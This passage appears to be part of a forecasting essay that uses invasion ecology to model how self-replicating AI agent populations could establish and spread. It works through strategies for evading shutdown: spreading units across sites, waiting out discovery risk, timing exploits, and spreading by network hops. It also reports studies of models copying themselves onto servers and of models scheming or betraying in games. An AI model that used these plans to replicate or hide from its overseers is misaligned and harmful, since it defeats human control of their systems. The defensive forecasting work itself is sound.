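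An example shows why both matter. Suppose an organisation has 200 beetles, and releasing them all together succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It could instead make four releases of 50, each with a 25 per cent chance of success. (These numbers are also invented.) The four small releases produce one population on average, while the large one produces 0.8. But the small releases have only a 68 per cent chance of producing at least one population, compared with 80 per cent for the large one. An organisation with no established population might therefore prefer the large release, while one that already has a population might prefer the small ones. If each small release succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, the large release would be better on both measures. If each succeeded more than about 33 per cent of the time, the small releases would be better on both.

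Organisers rarely know how well small releases will do, so Shea and Possingham strongly recommend mixing large and small releases early in a programme to learn faster. A population of planning agents could vary the size of its early groups for the same reason, and a forecaster might mistake that variation for unplanned dispersal.

### What happened when people varied the size of releases

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a threshold exists. For *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions* (1999), Fritzi Grevstad released two species of leaf beetle onto purple loosestrife, an invasive wetland plant, in groups of 20, 60, 180 and 540. Over three years, larger groups established more often. They also grew faster per head, which is the sign of a demographic Allee effect. But growth varied a lot among sites that received the same number of beetles, so a large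 group did not guarantee success.

Memmott and colleagues found no evidence of an Allee effect when they released broom-feeding insects. Even some single pairs left surviving populations, so any threshold for that insect must be very low. At the survival rates they recorded, 270 insects released in one place would leave one population, while the same insects released as 135 pairs would leave 27 on average. The figure of 27 is rough and requires 135 suitable sites, but pooling the insects to get them past a supposed threshold would still have wasted most of them.

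Williams and colleagues tried smaller groups of another leaf beetle in New Zealand. They placed patches of potted host plants at 30 isolated sites and released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 unmated adults at each, using five sites per group size. After 19 weeks they counted a population as established if any offspring had reached the pupal stage. Eleven of the 30 had failed, all of which had started with 16 beetles or fewer. Growth per head rose with group size, then declined or levelled off, probably because the patches were small and the beetles competed for food.

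Williams and colleagues take this as cautious support for an Allee effect, and suggest that small groups may have suffered from predators or had trouble finding mates. The evidence is weak, since group size explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in growth. The calculation also replaced zero offspring with a tiny number, which gives a failed population a very large negative growth rate. All the failures were in small groups, so a few chance extinctions could have produced much of the rising part of the curve. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate an Allee effect from chance.

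They advise releasing at least 100 beetles. Groups of 40 might be enough for one season, but winter and differences between sites would reduce the odds of establishment. Earlier releases of about 200 had established at several sites. Planning agents unsure of their threshold might likewise gather more units than the formula requires.

### When spreading the risk beats pooling

Pooling does not protect against a disaster that destroys a whole site. Such disasters destroyed about 30 per cent of Memmott's release sites within five years.

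Suppose 1,000 founders can be split among several sites, a group needs at least 463 members to grow, and each site has an independent 30 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its group. If nothing else goes wrong, a single group of 1,000 has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If the founders form two groups of 500, the chance that at least one survives is 91 per cent. Three groups of 333 would all be too small and would probably die out. The best plan is to form as many groups as possible while keeping each one safely above the threshold. If the threshold were 86, the founders could form ten groups of 100, and at least one group would almost certainly survive.

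Spreading out protects the population only if disasters strike sites separately. A hard frost can kill every beetle population in a district, and one software repair can close every site that runs the same program. If all the sites share a 30 per cent risk, two groups have the same 70 per cent chance of surviving as one. A planner would then gain more from choosing sites that differ than from adding more sites.

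Unlike beetles, AI units can work together without being in the same place. Beetles have to meet to mate, so grouping them exposes them all to the same frost. A thousand units on a thousand computers could combine their work over a network and lose only one unit each time somebody shut down a computer. As long as they could communicate, they would have most of the benefit of a large group and most of the safety of being scattered.

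The population would then be vulnerable to losing communication. In the Crawley–Tanaka example, defenders would have to shut down 538 of 1,000 collaborating units to push the population below the threshold. If they instead split it into ten groups of 100 that couldn't reach one another, every group would start to shrink, even though all 1,000 units were still running. If the groups reconnected before losing too many members, they would start growing again.

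## Allow for chosen timing

A group that is too small to grow may do best to wait for more units. Waiting can help a lone unit too, because a site that is hard to settle this week may be easier next month. The baseline formula doesn't account for waiting.

### Arriving in a good or a bad period

*Establishment Probability in Fluctuating Environments* (Haccou and Iwasa, 1996) models newcomers that arrive while conditions keep changing. Each individual has a random number of offspring per period, and the average number varies between periods. The chance of establishment therefore depends on when a newcomer arrives, even if all newcomers are alike.

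Haccou's *Implications of environmental fluctuations for establishment probability* points out that a new line is most likely to die out in its first few generations, so conditions on arrival matter a lot. Suppose that individuals normally average 1.2 offspring per season, but a newcomer averages 2 if its first season is good and 0.5 if it is bad. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for random counts, each individual alive after the first season has a 31 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. The newcomer's chance is 47 per cent if its first season is good and 15 per cent if it is bad, even though conditions are identical from then on.

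For an AI unit, suppose one week in ten is favourable at the site it wants to settle. An attempt succeeds 50 per cent of the time in a favourable week and 5 per cent of the time in an ordinary one. An attempt in a random week succeeds with probability:

0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5 per cent

Ten blind attempts in ten separate weeks have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, as the baseline formula predicts. If all ten come in the same week, the chance is only 46 per cent, because that week is probably an ordinary one. Haccou and Iwasa proved more generally that newcomers arriving one after another have a better chance of success than the same number arriving together.

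Spreading arrivals out over time helps less when good and bad periods come in long runs, because successive newcomers then meet similar conditions. Haccou and Serra found in *Establishment versus population growth in spatiotemporally varying environments* that longer runs can instead make establishment more likely when newcomers reach two locations, conditions at the two don't improve and worsen together, and few individuals move between them.

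### Waiting for a favourable week

The newcomers in these models don't choose when to arrive. Now suppose a unit can recognise a favourable week and makes its one attempt only then. In every ordinary week it waits, with a 2 per cent risk that somebody discovers it and shuts it down. Its overall chance of success, V, follows from the same kind of equation as the search for a weak site:

V = 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.98 × V

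This gives V = 0.05/0.118, or about 42 per cent. The 9.5 per cent average is therefore too low by a factor of more than four, although the site and the unit's skill at settling it are the same.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of discovery is low enough. Let h be the weekly risk. In an ordinary week, a unit that acts at once succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If it waits one week and then acts whatever the conditions, it succeeds with probability (1 − h) × 0.095. Waiting is better when:

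(1 − h) × 0.095 > 0.05, so h < 1 − 0.05/0.095, or about 47 per cent

Comparing an immediate attempt with a longer wait gives the same limit, because the unit faces the same choice in every ordinary week.

| Weekly risk of discovery | Success if the unit waits for a favourable week |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 47% | about 9.5%, the same as acting in a random week |

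The limit is this high because an attempt is ten times as likely to succeed in a favourable week as in an ordinary one. If attempts in favourable weeks succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, waiting would stop being worthwhile at a weekly risk of about 9 per cent.

Defenders could make favourable weeks rarer. Halving the frequency of such weeks lowers the blind unit's chance from 9.5 to about 7 per cent and the waiting unit's from 42 to 36 per cent. Raising the weekly risk of discovery from 2 to 5 per cent lowers the waiting unit's chance slightly more, but doesn't affect a blind unit that acts on arrival. How often defenders notice a unit before it attempts anything matters here too, as it does with units that inspect sites before choosing one.

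Waiting also changes when attempts happen. If a hundred blind units each chose a random week, their attempts would be spread fairly evenly, but if they all waited for the same favourable week, none would try until it came and then all would try at once. There is a 35 per cent chance that no favourable week comes in the first ten. A forecaster could correctly predict the number of settlements in a year and still be unprepared for the week when nearly all of them occur.

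### What the agent has to know

To follow this rule, a unit has to recognise a favourable week. If it also mistakes one ordinary week in five for a favourable one, it makes many of its attempts too early, and its chance of success falls from 42 to 20 per cent.

It also needs a rough idea of how often favourable weeks come, how much better they are, and how likely it is to be shut down while waiting. A unit that estimated the weekly risk of shutdown at 10 per cent when it was really 2 would still be right to wait, since both figures are well below 47. The serious mistake is to wait for a week that never comes, because the chance of success is then zero, compared with 5 per cent if the unit had acted at once.

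Waiting also helps less if the unit has a deadline or if favourable weeks come in runs. A unit that has only ten weeks, and acts in the last one even if it is unfavourable, has a 32 per cent chance of success. If favourable runs average five weeks and ordinary runs average 45, the chance falls to 28 per cent even without a deadline, because a unit that arrives in an ordinary run usually has a long and dangerous wait. One week in ten is still favourable in that case, so a unit that knew only this frequency would overestimate its chance of success.

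Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) describes how much prior knowledge helps in a related problem, where offers of different value arrive one at a time and the decision maker must take or refuse each before seeing the next. If the values come independently from a known distribution, the best rule guarantees an average of about 74.5 per cent of the expected highest value. If the decision maker knows nothing about the values in advance and the offers come in random order, the guarantee is about 36.8 per cent. An agent new to a site may therefore gain much less from waiting than one that has watched the site for a year or can learn from units that have.

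When offers can take many values, the best rule is often a threshold. *BEACON* (2025) summarises a classic version in which seeing each further offer reduces the searcher's payoff by a fixed amount. The searcher should stop as soon as the best offer so far reaches the threshold. The threshold is lower when that reduction is larger, and higher when a few rare offers are exceptionally good.

### When acting may use up the opportunity

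In the example, the unit makes only one attempt, but it may be able to use the same means of entry repeatedly until somebody notices. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when to use what they call a cyber resource, a means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. Using the resource may reveal it, but if its owner waits, the target may fix the weakness anyway.

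Their model depends on three things.

- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. They change from period to period. The owner knows the current stakes and the likelihood of each future level, but not when a given level will occur.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner doesn't use it.

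The owner chooses a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let f be the share of periods in which they do, and G the average gain in those periods. A gain one period from now is worth w times the same gain today. The value of the resource is then:

V = f × (G + wSV) + (1 − f) × wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = fG / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)]

With a higher threshold, the owner uses the resource less often but gains more on average each time. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, and w is 0.9. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, the resource is worth 5.5 when the owner uses it every year and 2.9 when the owner waits for a six. The best policy is to use it on a three or higher, which makes it worth 5.8.

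Stealth and persistence both make a resource more valuable, but persistence favours waiting and stealth favours earlier use. When stealth is half of persistence, the best threshold rises from one to four as persistence rises from 0.1 to 1, because a resource that will last can be saved for a better occasion. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from three to one as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8, because using the resource is less likely to mean losing it. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the best threshold rises from three to four if the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

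The stopping problem is a special case of this model. If the stakes are the chance of success, stealth is zero, persistence is 0.98 and w is 1, the formula again gives 42 per cent. The model also covers a unit that can survive an attempt and go on to settle other sites. Suppose such a unit still has a 2 per cent risk of discovery in each week it waits, but a 20 per cent risk in each week it makes an attempt. If it tries every week, it settles about 0.5 sites on average before somebody shuts it down. If it tries only in favourable weeks, it settles about 1.3. But if the risk in an attempt is only 4 per cent, it averages 2.4 sites by trying every week and 2.3 by waiting for favourable ones, so waiting no longer helps. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable planner will wait longer, because better concealment could make it act sooner.

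For persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cite research on two web browsers. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws, which would put persistence close to 1. Axelrod and Iliev also expected that more effort to find flaws would lower persistence and lead owners to use their resources sooner. The browser figures are more than a decade old, and if AI systems speed up the search for flaws, saving a flaw for later becomes riskier.

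In the model, the target is passive except for fixed chances that it discovers or repairs the weakness. Axelrod and Iliev suggest extending the model to two sides that respond to each other. They also compare the model with four historical cases, but they judge stealth, persistence and stakes from the same events the model is supposed to explain, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

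### Why newcomers can stay unnoticed for years

Ecologists use the word "lag" for a delay between a species' arrival and its visible growth or spread. Robeck, Essl and colleagues, in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, looked for lags in herbarium records from nine regions, including Australia, Japan and the United States. They analysed more than 5,700 cases in which a foreign plant had become established, and found a lag in 35 per cent of them. The average lag was about 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple, which was first recorded in the United Kingdom in 1613.

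Steady growth can look like a lag. If ten founders double their numbers every month and people notice the population only when it reaches 10,000, nothing seems to happen for about ten months. After five months, the population has only about 320 members, or 3 per cent of the number at which people notice it. A population below its critical size can also stay small until luck or new arrivals push it above that size.

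Other lags end because the species or its surroundings change. Plants may need generations to adapt to a new place, or they may first land somewhere barely suitable and expand only when some of their seeds reach a better climate. Robeck and colleagues found different climates in the lag and expansion phases for 98 per cent of the lagging species they could test. This fits the idea that plants had to reach a suitable climate first, but the researchers acknowledge that uneven specimen collection could also explain the difference. The region also seems to matter, since 58 per cent of the plants established in more than one region had a lag in some regions but not in others.

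Some lags come from poor detection. The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down* describes how an insect may be well established before anyone finds it, after which specialists still have to identify it, publish the record and add it to a database. Staff shortages slow this process. Historical records can also distort the length of a lag. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* cites average lags of 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs introduced to Europe, which researchers estimated by comparing planting lists with later botanical surveys. The true dates of introduction and first spread were often unknown, and decades could pass between surveys. Experimental plantings in Hawaii, which have better records, point to much shorter lags.

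### How much a quiet period proves

If arrivals act at once, a quiet period is good evidence that they have failed or never came, but it is weaker evidence if they may be waiting to act.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a unit is present at a site. Defenders would notice 80 per cent of attempts, and would notice a waiting unit in 2 per cent of weeks. Ten weeks pass, none of them favourable, and nobody notices anything. If the unit would have tried every week, the forecaster can now practically rule out its presence. If it would have waited for a favourable week, the chance that it is present has fallen only to 45 per cent.

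A single favourable week without an attempt would lower that chance from 50 to 17 per cent, far more than ten ordinary weeks would. So when agents may be planning, a forecaster should pay more attention to how many good opportunities have passed without an attempt than to how much time has passed. This requires knowing which weeks the agents would consider favourable, and their aims may be hard to guess. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn defenders that they may misjudge their own vulnerability if they look only at periods when the stakes are low or moderate.

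In *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, Duncan recommends forecasting lags with a hazard function, which gives the chance that something happens in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. In the stopping example, the waiting unit's hazard of settling is zero in an ordinary week and 50 per cent in a favourable one. A forecaster who fitted a smooth curve to ten ordinary weeks would predict that the hazard stays near zero.

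A lag is only weak evidence of planning. Plants don't plan, yet 35 per cent of the plant invasions in the herbarium records had a lag. Suppose that one AI population in ten plans, and that 70 per cent of populations that plan have a lag, compared with the same 35 per cent of those that don't. A lag would then raise the probability of planning from 10 to 18 per cent, and another explanation would still be much more likely.

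Analysts can also easily invent a convincing explanation after a lag ends. Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, simulated a population spreading across a fragmented landscape and ended its lag with a sudden change in how it dispersed. Even under these controlled conditions, they could hardly predict lags. They also found a real risk of crediting the end of a lag to something that merely happened at about the same time. An analyst who saw a population of AI agents begin to grow just after a weakness appeared in its target could make the same mistake and conclude that the agents had been waiting for that weakness.

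### Do AI agents delay action for advantage?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin, and most of it comes from games and short tests. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In one game with a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth. One of the game's random accidents turned the attack into all-out nuclear war. Payne argues that the model exploited the reputation for restraint it had built.

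That may be right, but GPT-5.2 was also restrained in the four games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. The 18 quiet turns could therefore have been its usual behaviour until the approaching deadline changed it. Payne notes that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the story. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 may have timed its moves strategically in a different way. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once the conflict had become nuclear. A player that treated its reputation as a resource in Axelrod and Iliev's sense would behave like this, but so might one that became more aggressive under pressure.

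Models' behaviour in other games is similarly hard to interpret. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose models without special training schemed and betrayed allies in the board game Diplomacy. *When Agents Lie* (2026) examined models' private plans in repeated games and found that they had planned most of their broken commitments beforehand. The rate depended heavily on the game, with GPT-5.2 breaking a commitment in 97 per cent of trials of one game and 15 per cent of another. In the strategy game of *Age of LLM* (2026), models often sent no message while secretly preparing a decisive weapon. This could be concealment, but messages were optional, and the paper acknowledges that the models may simply have forgotten to send one.

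Models often wait for a larger reward when given an explicit choice. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) offered a small Google model one point immediately or two points if it waited about twenty steps. It waited in 76 per cent of 19,200 runs. The result depended strongly on the character it had to play, such as a child who craves sweets. Without an assigned age or craving, it almost always waited. Waiting carried no risk in this test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the size of the reward and the length of the delay, and found that most models did not discount later rewards in any consistent way.

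Language models are also poor at keeping track of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model processes pieces of text and doesn't directly perceive the time that passes between them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within a few minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations when they were told only the total time allowed, and in 32 per cent when every message told them how much time was left. When the limit was a number of turns instead, they reached a deal about 99 per cent of the time, so they were clearly able to negotiate. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing even with timestamps, so giving them a clock doesn't fully solve the problem.

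Newer models still make many mistakes of this kind. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated home where conditions change while the agents think. Of the 15 tasks that depended on timing, Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement in ten, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in eight. But agents can improve with practice. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), agents used feedback from earlier attempts to judge how long to wait for slow computer operations, though only in short tasks.

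These weaknesses may not matter much to an agent that has to wait for weeks, because an ordinary program can keep time and wake the agent on a set date or when some condition is met. The software around the Toronto worm similarly made up for some weaknesses of the worm's model. Judging whether the moment is right and whether waiting longer is worth the risk would be harder to hand over to a program.

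None of these experiments shows an agent holding back for weeks because it expected a better opportunity. Researchers could test this more directly with a harmless version of the stopping problem, giving agents a simulated task with the success rates used above and varying the weekly risk of losing everything. Agents that plan well should wait when the risk is 10 per cent and act at once when it is 60 per cent. Agents that just tend to be patient or impatient would do the same in both cases.

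## Recalculate how fast and in what pattern the population spreads

Once a population is established, it starts to spread. If animals move at random, ecologists can estimate how fast they spread from their growth rate and their rate of movement. Planning can change both rates. For AI agents, a forecaster also has to decide how to define the distance between two computers.

### A front that moves at constant speed

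Suppose animals wander at random and breed wherever they are. Let r be the growth rate per head while the population is sparse. The diffusion coefficient, D, measures how quickly individuals drift apart. On a flat landscape, an animal's average squared distance from its starting point grows by 4D a year.

After t years, growth has multiplied the population by e^(rt). At distance x from the starting point, random movement has thinned it by a factor of roughly e^(−x²/4Dt). The edge of the population lies where the two factors cancel out:

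rt = x²/(4Dt), so x = 2√(rD) × t

The edge therefore advances at a constant speed:

v = 2√(rD)

If r is 0.4 per year and D is 10 square kilometres per year, v is 2√(0.4 × 10), or 4 kilometres a year. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below unless they come from a named experiment.) Speed increases only with the square root of r, so a population that chose its sites well enough to raise r from 0.4 to 0.9 would advance at 6 kilometres a year.

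The formula assumes that individuals at the edge reproduce at least as well as those in the crowd behind them. With a strong Allee effect they don't, and the front advances only because individuals keep arriving from the crowd. In a common version of the model, the speed is proportional to 1 − 2a, where a is the critical density as a share of the maximum density. The front stops when a reaches one half, and above that the population retreats.

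### When a few individuals travel far

The formula also assumes that nobody travels very far in one go. To include long jumps, suppose that the population multiplies by R each year and that every individual then makes one jump. The speed is:

v = the smallest value, over all positive s, of ln[R × M(s)]/s

M(s) is the average of e^(s × jump), where jumps in the direction of the advance are positive and jumps the other way are negative. A larger s gives more weight to long forward jumps. If the dispersal kernel is bell-shaped, the speed of the advance reduces to 2√(rD), where r = ln R.

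If one animal in a hundred in the example above jumps 100 kilometres instead, half of them forwards and half backwards, and the rest move as before, the speed rises from 4 to about 16 kilometres a year. A real population would probably advance more slowly and less evenly, because the formula allows fractions of an animal, and the few animals that land far ahead may die out.

Some kernels have such fat tails that M(s) is infinite and no constant speed exists. To see why, compare two kernels.

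- In an exponential kernel with a mean of 1 kilometre, one jump in a thousand exceeds 7 kilometres and one in a million exceeds 14. When the population grows a thousandfold, its longest jumps get about 7 kilometres longer.
- In a kernel where the chance of exceeding x kilometres is 1/x², one jump in a thousand exceeds 32 kilometres and one in a million exceeds 1,000. When the population grows a thousandfold, its longest jumps get about 32 times longer.

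The front keeps a steady speed with the first kernel but accelerates with the second until the population runs out of room. Long jumps also change the pattern of spread by starting new populations far ahead of the main one, as happened when barges carried zebra mussels. These outposts can grow and merge before any continuous front arrives.

Ecologists estimate a dispersal kernel from past movements. When a population spreads without planning, the longest jumps in its kernel are mostly accidents, caused by things like a storm or a passing boat. An agent that plans will travel far whenever a distant site is worth the effort, so its kernel depends on where the good sites are. Defenders who secured all the good sites nearby could therefore lengthen its jumps.

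### What distance means for computers

The difficulty of getting from one site to another is a more useful measure than physical distance. It depends on how the machines are connected, whether they run the same software and whether access to one gives access to the other. Two laptops on the same desk may have no way to reach each other, while a server on another continent may accept the same password as the one next door.

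On a map drawn this way, most sites may be only a few steps apart. If each site leads to ten new ones, a population can reach a million sites in six steps. It then has little room to form a front, and it grows exponentially until suitable sites run short. The forecaster needs to estimate the doubling time and the number of suitable sites instead of the speed of a front.

A population that doubles at a steady rate leaves much less warning time than one that spreads as an expanding circle. Suppose each takes 100 days to fill a million sites. The circle's area grows with the square of time, so the spreading population fills the last half of the sites in the final 29 days. The doubling population needs about 20 doublings of five days each, so it fills the last half in the final five days.

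Real networks probably fall between these extremes. If a population takes a week to fill one company's machines and a month to find a way into the next company, its numbers will rise in steps. A forecaster who extrapolated from growth inside the first company would greatly overestimate the population's size in the following weeks.

### Birds that know when to leave and where to go

Animals that use information don't always spread faster. A 2022 extension of the bird simulation by Ponchon and colleagues separately tests how birds decide to leave and how they choose where to settle.

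The landscape is a grid of 20 columns and 300 rows. Each cell is a patch whose quality changes from year to year but tends to stay close to the previous year's. Birds start in the first three rows and stay in their own patches for 200 years, until their numbers settle. For the next 100 years they can move. The speed of spread is the average number of new rows they occupy each year during that period.

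The simulation compares two rules for leaving a patch. Under the uninformed rule, every adult has a 50 per cent chance of leaving each year. Under the informed rule, birds that bred successfully stay, and a bird that failed leaves with probability 0.85 × (1 − s), where s is the share of adults in its patch that succeeded. Its chance of leaving is 85 per cent if all its neighbours failed too, and about 43 per cent if half of them succeeded. Young adults choosing their first patch count as failed breeders.

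To choose a destination, a bird inspects 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 random patches up to 2, 4 or 8 cells away. It ranks occupied patches by how well the residents bred and empty ones by the quality of the environment. With a fixed probability it prefers an empty patch, and otherwise an occupied one. It settles in the best patch of the preferred kind that it has seen, or stays at home if it has seen none. In a comparison case, birds inspect nothing and settle in a random patch within reach.

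Informed leaving roughly halved the speed of spread because fewer birds set out. In a patch where 60 per cent of adults breed successfully, about 14 per cent of experienced adults leave under the informed rule, compared with 50 per cent under the uninformed rule. Good patches produce the most potential colonists, but birds there have little reason to move.

Birds spread faster when they searched more widely. Informed leavers that chose an empty patch half of the time and inspected two patches advanced 0.2 rows a year if they could look two cells away, 0.4 if they could look four and 0.8 if they could look eight. With twelve inspections at the longest range, the speed reached one row a year. These gains are larger than the loss from informed leaving, so informed leavers that search widely could still spread faster than careless leavers that search close to home.

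Willingness to settle in empty patches mattered as much. If the birds always chose occupied patches, the population didn't spread at all. Above some level of willingness, birds that inspected patches spread faster than birds that settled at random. That level was lower when the inspecting birds searched more widely, so even birds that preferred occupied patches could spread faster than random settlers.

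The rules also produced different spatial patterns. Informed leavers formed a dense core that ended abruptly, while uninformed leavers formed a thinner core with a long, sparse front. This front was longest when the uninformed leavers inspected many patches and preferred empty ones. Ecologists might be able to infer the behaviour from the shape of the front, but they would need good counts of how many animals live in each place.

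Every bird in a given run follows the same rules, whereas birds in real populations differ. If the tendency to travel far is inherited, the birds that travel farthest collect at the front and breed with one another, and the front may speed up over the generations. The widest searches may also be rare in nature, since the earlier version of the simulation favoured fewer than five inspections.

### Seeking company or avoiding it

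In the bird simulation, information affects both how many animals leave and where they go. In *Hybridization and introgression during density‐dependent range expansion*, Quilodrán, Nussberger and colleagues (2019) kept the proportion of emigrants fixed and varied only the direction they moved. They released 50 simulated invaders at the centre of a 100-by-100 grid of patches that another species already occupied, and let each emigrant move to one of the four neighbouring patches.

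Under a random rule, each neighbouring patch receives a quarter of the emigrants. Under a gregarious rule, its share is proportional to the number of the invader's own kind living there. A solitary rule makes the share proportional to one divided by that number. (An empty patch counts as having 0.1 individuals, so that the sums still work.)

Near the front, these rules distribute emigrants very differently. If one neighbouring patch is empty and the other three hold ten invaders each, the empty patch receives 25 per cent of the emigrants under the random rule, 97 per cent under the solitary rule and 0.3 per cent under the gregarious rule. As expected, gregarious invaders took longer to colonise the whole grid and solitary ones took less time.

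Quilodrán and colleagues then applied the model to European wildcats, which have been returning to the Jura Mountains since Switzerland protected the species in 1962. The solitary rule explained the genetic traces of interbreeding with domestic cats better than the other two, which fits the wildcat's territorial habits. This support is indirect because the test compares genes, not the dates when cats reached each place.

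In both models, attraction to one's own kind slows spread. Informed movement can slow it or speed it up, depending on whether the information leads animals towards each other or towards unused space.

### What carries over to agents that can judge an empty site

The birds avoid empty patches partly because no residents are there to show how well a newcomer would do. An AI unit may not need residents to judge a site. If units have settled on ten machines with the same software, a unit that plans can predict that an unused eleventh machine of the same kind will suit it. The preference for occupied sites that stopped the birds entirely therefore need not hold the units back.

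The slowdown from informed leaving is also doubtful for AI agents. A successful breeder has a reason to stay because a bird that leaves gives up its old patch. A unit can start another elsewhere and keep its own site, which removes the main reason for the halved speed. Success may even lead a unit to make more attempts, since a good site gives it more computing power to use on them.

Spread in bursts could return if units expand only when they need something. An agent that wants more computing power for one task has no reason to keep expanding once it has enough. Such a population would behave a little like the water fleas that left when they were hungry, with quiet periods followed by bursts. A forecast based on constant movement would be too high between bursts and too low during them.

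The advantage of searching widely seems the finding most likely to carry over. A unit that can compare distant sites can skip a poorly suited region that would stop a local search. The population would then spread according to the quality of sites instead of their distance from the start, filling the best sites first and leaving gaps between them. But many units could go to the wrong places at once if decoys mislead them or if a machine's software is a poor guide to its defences.

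### Copies that make further copies

A population of agents spreads only if its copies can make further copies. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether they can in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. They then used saved successful copies to start the next round against a different server.

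Most of the data concern Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

| Step in the chain | Success when the model did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original to first copy | 9 of 47, or 19% | 9 of 124, or 7% |
| First copy to second | 10 of 114, or 9% | 10 of 114, or 9% |
| Second copy to third | 6 of 94, or 6% | 6 of 421, or 1% |

With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all three is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 1 in 1,000. If refusals count as failures, it is about 1 in 11,000. The refusals often depended on how the researchers worded the instruction, and somebody who wanted the copies to spread could train the refusals away. The 1 in 11,000 figure is therefore the better guide for a model used as its makers intended, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is better for a model under hostile control.

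Repeated attempts make success much more likely. With ten independent attempts at each step, the chances of at least one success are about 88, 60 and 48 per cent, and the chance of completing the chain is about 25 per cent. This calculation follows only one successful copy from each step. If every successful copy goes on to make ten attempts of its own, the chance of at least one third-generation copy rises to about 50 per cent. On average there would be 1.07 such copies, so the population would barely sustain itself over three generations.

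The attempts may not be independent, though, since a copy that lacks a necessary file will fail every time. The falling rates from step to step suggest such a problem but don't prove it, because the servers also differed. Copies gained control in 64 per cent of attempts at the first step and at least 94 per cent at the later two, but the share of controlled servers that ended up with a working copy fell from 30 per cent to 9 and then to 7. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after gaining control to file transfers that took too long and to agents that ran out of room for the text they were working with.

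A stronger parent doesn't necessarily help beyond the first step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy of the Qwen model in 81 per cent of its attempts, but it had no access to its own weights and so could not copy itself. If the Qwen copies then continued at their usual rates, the chance of completing three steps would be about 1 in 220. Cubing the 81 per cent would give 53 per cent, because it wrongly assumes that the Qwen copies succeed as often as Opus.

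### Three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes

In a separate run, Air and colleagues started a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to the United States, the next copy reached Finland and the third reached India, all without human help. The three hops in this successful chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

The researchers had set up each machine so that the agent knew which one to go to next, and the order of the countries had nothing to do with geography. They report one completed chain, which provides a travel time but no success rate. In the main tests, the same model had made a first copy in 33 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. It would be a mistake to combine the larger model's success rates with the smaller model's speed as though they described one population.

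Treating the 54 minutes as a steady doubling time would be an even bigger mistake. A population that doubled that often would have more than 100 million members after a day, far more than the number of suitable machines it could find. Each server in the experiment had the expensive processors the model needs, one easy weakness and no active defence. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it. The agents were also following instructions, so the results measure their ability to spread, not their inclination to do so.

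File size is another obstacle. The larger model is about 119 gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers that large to attract attention on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues reply in effect that companies working with AI move such files routinely, and they cite a typical detection time of ten days. Both views could be right about different networks. The servers best equipped to run a large model tend to belong to organisations where a large transfer looks normal.

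### Slow spread through household devices

The shortage of powerful servers would matter less if a model could run on cheap devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, with a doubling time of days.

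The researchers tested parts of the process separately. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. To test spread, they used a simplified network of eight simulated devices with the security largely removed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

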